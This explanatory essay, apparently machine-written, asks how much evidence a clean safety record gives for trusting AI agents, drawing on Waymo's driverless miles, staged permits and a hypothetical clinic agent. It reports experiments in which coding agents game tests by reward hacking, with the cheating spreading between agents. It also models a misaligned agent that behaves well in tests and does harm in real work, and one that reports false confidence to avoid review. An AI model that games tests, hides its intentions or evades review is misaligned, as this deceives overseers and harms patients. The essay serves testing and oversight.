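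Short records often miss rare failures. If an agent fails once in 1,000 cases, a run of 300 trials will show no failures 74 percent of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰ is about 0.74. At a clinic whose agent handles 200 cases a day, that rate would mean a failure about every five days.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars were no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a death rate that low to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one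 could be enough to show that the cars were no worse on injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone, and that safety would become harder to measure as the cars became safer.

### What 271 million miles show

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has now driven almost that far. It reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. Its cars had roughly 180 crashes that injured someone, 82 percent fewer than the 1,020 or so expected of average human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities. They had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, 95 percent fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers.

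IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from a safety institute funded by American insurers, found much the same over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. In Austin they crashed 4 percent more often than people, but they had driven relatively little there.

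The record is weaker evidence about deaths, which Waymo counts together with serious injuries. At the national rate, 271 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's standard.

This is still the best evidence anyone has for using results to judge a system that acts. Unlike a parole table, a driverless car makes its own decisions in traffic and can kill people. Its task is narrow, because it only has to take passengers from one place to another on certain roads. The harm is easy to count, because crashes leave damaged cars and injured people, and federal rules require companies to report them. The miles come from real trips rather than simulations.

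The clinic agent could build up a record in real use too, but it lacks most of the other advantages. Its job already covers several kinds of work, and the managers may add another next month. Nobody knows how often a human nurse does harm per message sent, so there is no benchmark like crashes per mile. When a patient slowly gets worse at another hospital, there is no equivalent of a crash report, and the agent may be the one keeping the notes. Even for cars, the needed figures are scarce. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish how far their cars drive without a driver.

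### The freeway suspension

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It had done the same in May after similar incidents, taken corrective action and gradually brought the rides back from late July.

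The suspension doesn't contradict the 82 percent figure, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. By the company's account, the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have counted against that figure anyway. The regulator noticed dangerous behaviour before it showed up in the crash figures, and had the power to stop the cars. If it had looked only at the crash record, it would have had no reason to step in.

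Remote staff can also step in when a Waymo car has trouble, according to Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT. He told Sataua that "it is not autonomous driving". Waymo's crash record therefore supports taking the driver out of the car, but it can't show how the cars would have performed without the remote staff or the regulator, because they have never driven without them. Waymo judges separately whether the cars are safe enough before it releases each version of its software, and doesn't treat the crash record as proof that they are.

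### Two assumptions behind the number

The rule of three works only if the trials resemble later use. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), agrees with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but notes that their calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used".

A small gap in the trials can make an agent look much safer than it is. The clinic agent might get through 3,000 test cases without a failure, which would put its failure rate on such cases below 0.1 percent. But if one real case in 50 offers an opportunity that the tests never included, and the agent misuses it every time, its failure rate at the clinic is at least 2 percent. Running another 3,000 tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem.

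The system can change too. Reimer points out that Waymo constantly updates its cars and software, so a car on the road today may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles. If the clinic's 3,000 clean cases were spread evenly over six versions of the agent, the current version has only 500, and the limit rises to 0.6 percent. Ignoring the older versions would usually be too strict, since each version tends to resemble the last. But a new version can be much worse. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated challenges, GPT-6 Astra was much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

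The other assumption is that failures are independent. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that the spring freeway incidents led to a recall of 3,871 cars, all with the same driving system. A fault in that system is present in every car, so their failures are not independent.

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents, and each fails on average one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, she will see about 300 of them in 300 days, enough to estimate the rate well. Now suppose instead that the agents are identical copies and fail only when a rare event, such as a change in a shared database, makes them all fail at once. There is then a 74 percent chance that she sees no failures in 300 days. She might claim 300,000 days of work without a failure, but she has only 300 days of evidence about this kind of failure.

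Formulas can have this problem too. If every parole board used the same faulty table, they would all make the same mistakes. But a mistake in one board's table could not spread to another's.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents can sometimes pick up one another's mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test contained a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code to get around a test. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or report the fault.

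Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, the model cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, agents could see their teammates' submissions and whether the automatic check had accepted them. When an agent saw that a teammate's cheat had passed, it cheated 94 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent when it saw only honest work.

Catching cheats didn't fully stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats also cheated. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The share of cheaters grew from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached 12 percent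 when they posted warnings.

These results cause two problems for someone relying on the rule of three. First, testing agents one at a time would have given a figure of 7 percent, and more tests of the same kind would only have made that figure look more certain. Second, if one agent's cheating can lead its teammates to cheat, the tester has to count teams rather than agents. Vaid's network experiment included 9,167 agents but only 12 networks. Even if none of the 12 had gone wrong, the true failure rate could still have been more than one network in five.

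A small change in the instructions also had a large effect. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. That statement was true, and a developer could easily include it without expecting harm.

The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The habit also didn't always last. All 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Models differed too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A hospital could reasonably prefer such a model, but it should test the agents in groups if it plans to use them in groups.

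### Tests that an agent can't recognise

The assumption that trials resemble later use is hardest to defend when an agent can tell a test from real work, as some models often can. Chen and colleagues show how much a tester could learn from an agent that is unable to tell the difference.

In this model, an agent takes *N* tests that look exactly like the one real task it may be given afterwards. Each time, it can do what the tester wants or something harmful. The tester gives it the real task only if it behaves well in every test. A misaligned agent gains *R* if it does the harmful thing in the real task, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets 0 if it never reaches the real task. Its actions in the tests affect its payoff only by determining whether it gets the real task.

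A misaligned agent that recognises the tests will behave well in all of them and then do harm, so the tests are worthless. The result changes if it can't tell which task is real and can't remember earlier ones. It then has to behave well with the same probability *p* every time. If it always behaves well, it reaches the real task but has to do what it dislikes there. If it never does, it fails the first test. On average it gets:

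*p*ᴺ × [(1 − *p*) × *R* − *p*]

The agent's best choice is *p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1). This is always below 1, so the agent's chance of passing every test shrinks as the number of tests grows.

| Number of tests | Chance that a misaligned agent passes them all if *R* = 1 | If *R* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 13% |
| 50 | Less than one in a trillion | 0.2% |

An agent with more to gain from doing harm takes more care to pass the tests, so the tester needs to run more of them. But in this model, enough tests will expose almost any misaligned agent.

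A clinic could approximate wiping an agent's memory by saving the agent's exact state in the middle of a real case and running copies from that point. Each copy would remember the patient but not the other copies. For some copies, the clinic would invent what happened next and see whether the agent took an opportunity to send the patient elsewhere. Chen and colleagues also show that the method still works if the agent notices clues about whether it is in a test, as long as every clue sometimes appears in tests.

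That condition would be hard to meet at a clinic. An agent that works there for months will see lab results arrive on time, staff who remember last week's messages and patients who turn up for appointments. If the tests can't imitate all of this, the agent may find something that appears only in real work. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that an agent able to tell the difference could hide its intentions until after testing. The model also covers only one real task, while a clinic agent would have thousands.

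*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers should allow for systems that understand their situation and reason strategically. Chen and both of his co-authors helped write the paper. For the clinic, this means that a test result should come with an account of what would have shown the agent that it was being tested. A hundred passes in tests that look like real cases could be stronger evidence than 10,000 in tests that don't.

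### Doctors have aims of their own too

Someone could object that no human professional meets this standard. Doctors want money, status and free time as well as healthy patients. A trainee who treats 300 patients without a serious mistake has shown only that her rate of serious mistakes is probably below 1 percent, yet hospitals soon let her work with little supervision.

Tests alone don't justify trusting her, as the objection says, but hospitals know much more about her than her test results. Medical schools have trained people like her for generations, and licensing boards and courts have long records of how often such people harm their patients. Her 300 patients add a little to that knowledge. A new AI model has no comparable history. The closest comparison is with earlier models, and the UK AI Security Institute's results show how much one model can differ from the next.

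A doctor who sends sick patients away to improve her figures could also lose her licence, income and perhaps her freedom, which gives her a reason to behave well even if her own aims are poor. Chen and colleagues assume that nobody can punish the agent in their model, but the law can punish a company instead. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* describes rules that let police send a notice to a company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. These rules should make companies more careful about what they build, but they affect the agent only through the company's choices.

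Doctors also differ from one another. If 1 percent of doctors would cheat to improve their figures, a health service with 1,000 doctors would have about ten cheats and 990 colleagues who might notice and report them. If there is a 1 percent chance that an AI model would cheat, a health service using 1,000 copies of it has a 99 percent chance of having no cheats and a 1 percent chance of having 1,000. The expected number is ten in both cases, but the service could survive ten dishonest doctors much more easily than 1,000 dishonest agents. The copies would also be unlikely to report one another if they all had the same aim.

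In other ways, being identical makes agents easier to trust. A clinic can put an agent through the same consultation 500 times with a fresh memory each time, which is impossible with a doctor. When Waymo finds a fault, it can correct thousands of cars with one software update, whereas correcting a bad habit among doctors can take years of retraining. If testers learn to use these advantages well, agents could eventually earn trust faster than people.

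Doctors remain under oversight after they qualify. Colleagues see their patients, pharmacists question their prescriptions, and boards can take away their licences. Treating an agent like a doctor would mean reducing its supervision in stages while keeping the power to withdraw its permissions.

### Permission in stages

Ezekiel Emanuel himself has proposed something close to this. Three months before the JAMA essay on autonomous AI, he wrote an article for the same journal with Alon Bergman and Robert Wachter. Axios' *AI doctors without guardrails* (2026) reports that they call for a licensing system for clinical AI like the one for doctors, and that they consider the existing federal framework for drugs and devices "ill suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems". Wachter, a physician, later disputed some of the essay's claims, but he and Emanuel agree that an AI should have to earn its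 permissions.

Utah is already trying a version of this with Doctronic's prescription chatbot. In the first phase of the pilot, a person must approve every renewal. The state medical board asked for the programme to be suspended in April 2026, saying it "potentially places Utah citizens at risk", but the agencies in charge cited the safeguards in the agreement and refused. The phases make sense, but a long run of approved renewals would prove little, because reviewers miss many bad actions. The state would learn more by planting errors and by following what happens to the patients.

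California issues permits for driverless cars in stages. Companies need one permit to test with a driver, another to test without one and a third to carry the public. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies hold the first permit and six hold the second, while only three have ever received the third. One of those three, Cruise, has since lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. If regulators could not withdraw a permit, they would need much stronger evidence before granting it.

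### Testing the agent and its reviewers together

The READY framework, which Chatrath and colleagues published in September 2026, describes how an agent and its reviewers can qualify together for real work. Most of them work at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. An organisation first sets a target, such as 90 percent of cases handled correctly, and uses one set of cases to find the cheapest review policy that seems to meet it. It then tests that policy, unchanged, on new cases. The agent and its reviewers qualify only if the lower limit of the confidence range is above the target. If they get 91 percent of 300 new cases right, the lower limit is about 88 percent, so they fail. With the same score on 3,000 cases, it is just over 90 percent, so they pass. If the organisation changes the policy after seeing the results, it has to start again with new cases.

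Chatrath and colleagues tested policies that send cases to a person when the agent says it isn't confident. Their formula for the share of cases that end well is:

reliability = (share accepted × success rate of accepted cases) + (share reviewed × success rate of reviewed cases)

If two agents each get 800 of 1,000 cases right, the one whose confidence is worse at predicting its errors needs more review. Suppose a reviewer takes the 300 cases about which each agent is least confident and decides 90 percent of them correctly. If those 300 include 150 of the first agent's 200 errors, the agent is right on 650 of the remaining 700 cases, and the combined result is 650 + 270 = 920 correct. If the second agent's confidence is no better than chance, the 300 include only 60 of its errors, and the result is 560 + 270 = 830.

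The same formula gives the minimum accuracy the reviewer needs. To reach 900 correct cases with the first agent, she must resolve at least 250 of her 300 correctly, or 83 percent. READY reports this minimum, which is useful because organisations often assume their reviewers are accurate without checking.

Like the rule of three, the framework assumes that the test cases are representative of later ones, and it requires counting patients or sites rather than single cases when results come in groups. Its main weakness with a misaligned agent is that it uses the agent's own confidence to choose what people see. An agent with the goal of sending sick patients elsewhere could avoid review of those cases by reporting high confidence in them. A clinic can guard against this by also reviewing a random sample and every action of certain kinds, whatever confidence the agent reports.

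### How long a record for which permission?

The rule of three also gives a rough answer to when a clinic can stop approving actions one at a time. Let *L* be the loss from a bad action, *c* the share of bad actions that a reviewer catches, and *k* the average cost of reviewing an action, including good actions that she wrongly blocks. After *n* clean cases, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, so dropping review should lose less than (3/*n*) × *c* × *L* per action. This is smaller than the cost of review when:

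*n* > 3 × *c* × *L* / *k*

In Yan's study of people supervising an AI assistant, reviewers caught about 60 percent of excessive actions and wrongly blocked about 6 percent of required ones. If we value a good action at 1 and ignore the reviewer's time, *k* is about 0.06, and the clinic needs about 30 × *L* clean cases.

| Permission | Loss from a bad action (invented) | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
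| Sending reminders | 1 | 30 |
| Renewing prescriptions | 50 | 1,500 |
| Transferring patients | 1,000 | 30,000 |

The clinic would have to check these cases more thoroughly than Yan's reviewers did, or it would count some failures as successes. The figures also hold only if the cases are independent and similar to later ones, so a clinic that uses many copies of one agent should require more cases. Still, the table supports the argument for less review of routine work. A clinic could easily collect 30 clean cases from a few weeks of reminders, and a busy one might collect 1,500 prescription renewals in a year.

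By the same calculation, the clinic would need a much longer record before giving up the off switch. Keeping the switch adds almost no burden per action and blocks no good actions, so *k* is tiny, while the loss it could prevent includes every copy of the agent going wrong at once. If *k* is 0.0001, *L* is 1,000 and the switch always works, the clinic would need 30 million clean cases. If the developer replaced the model halfway through, much of that record would come from an agent the clinic no longer uses.
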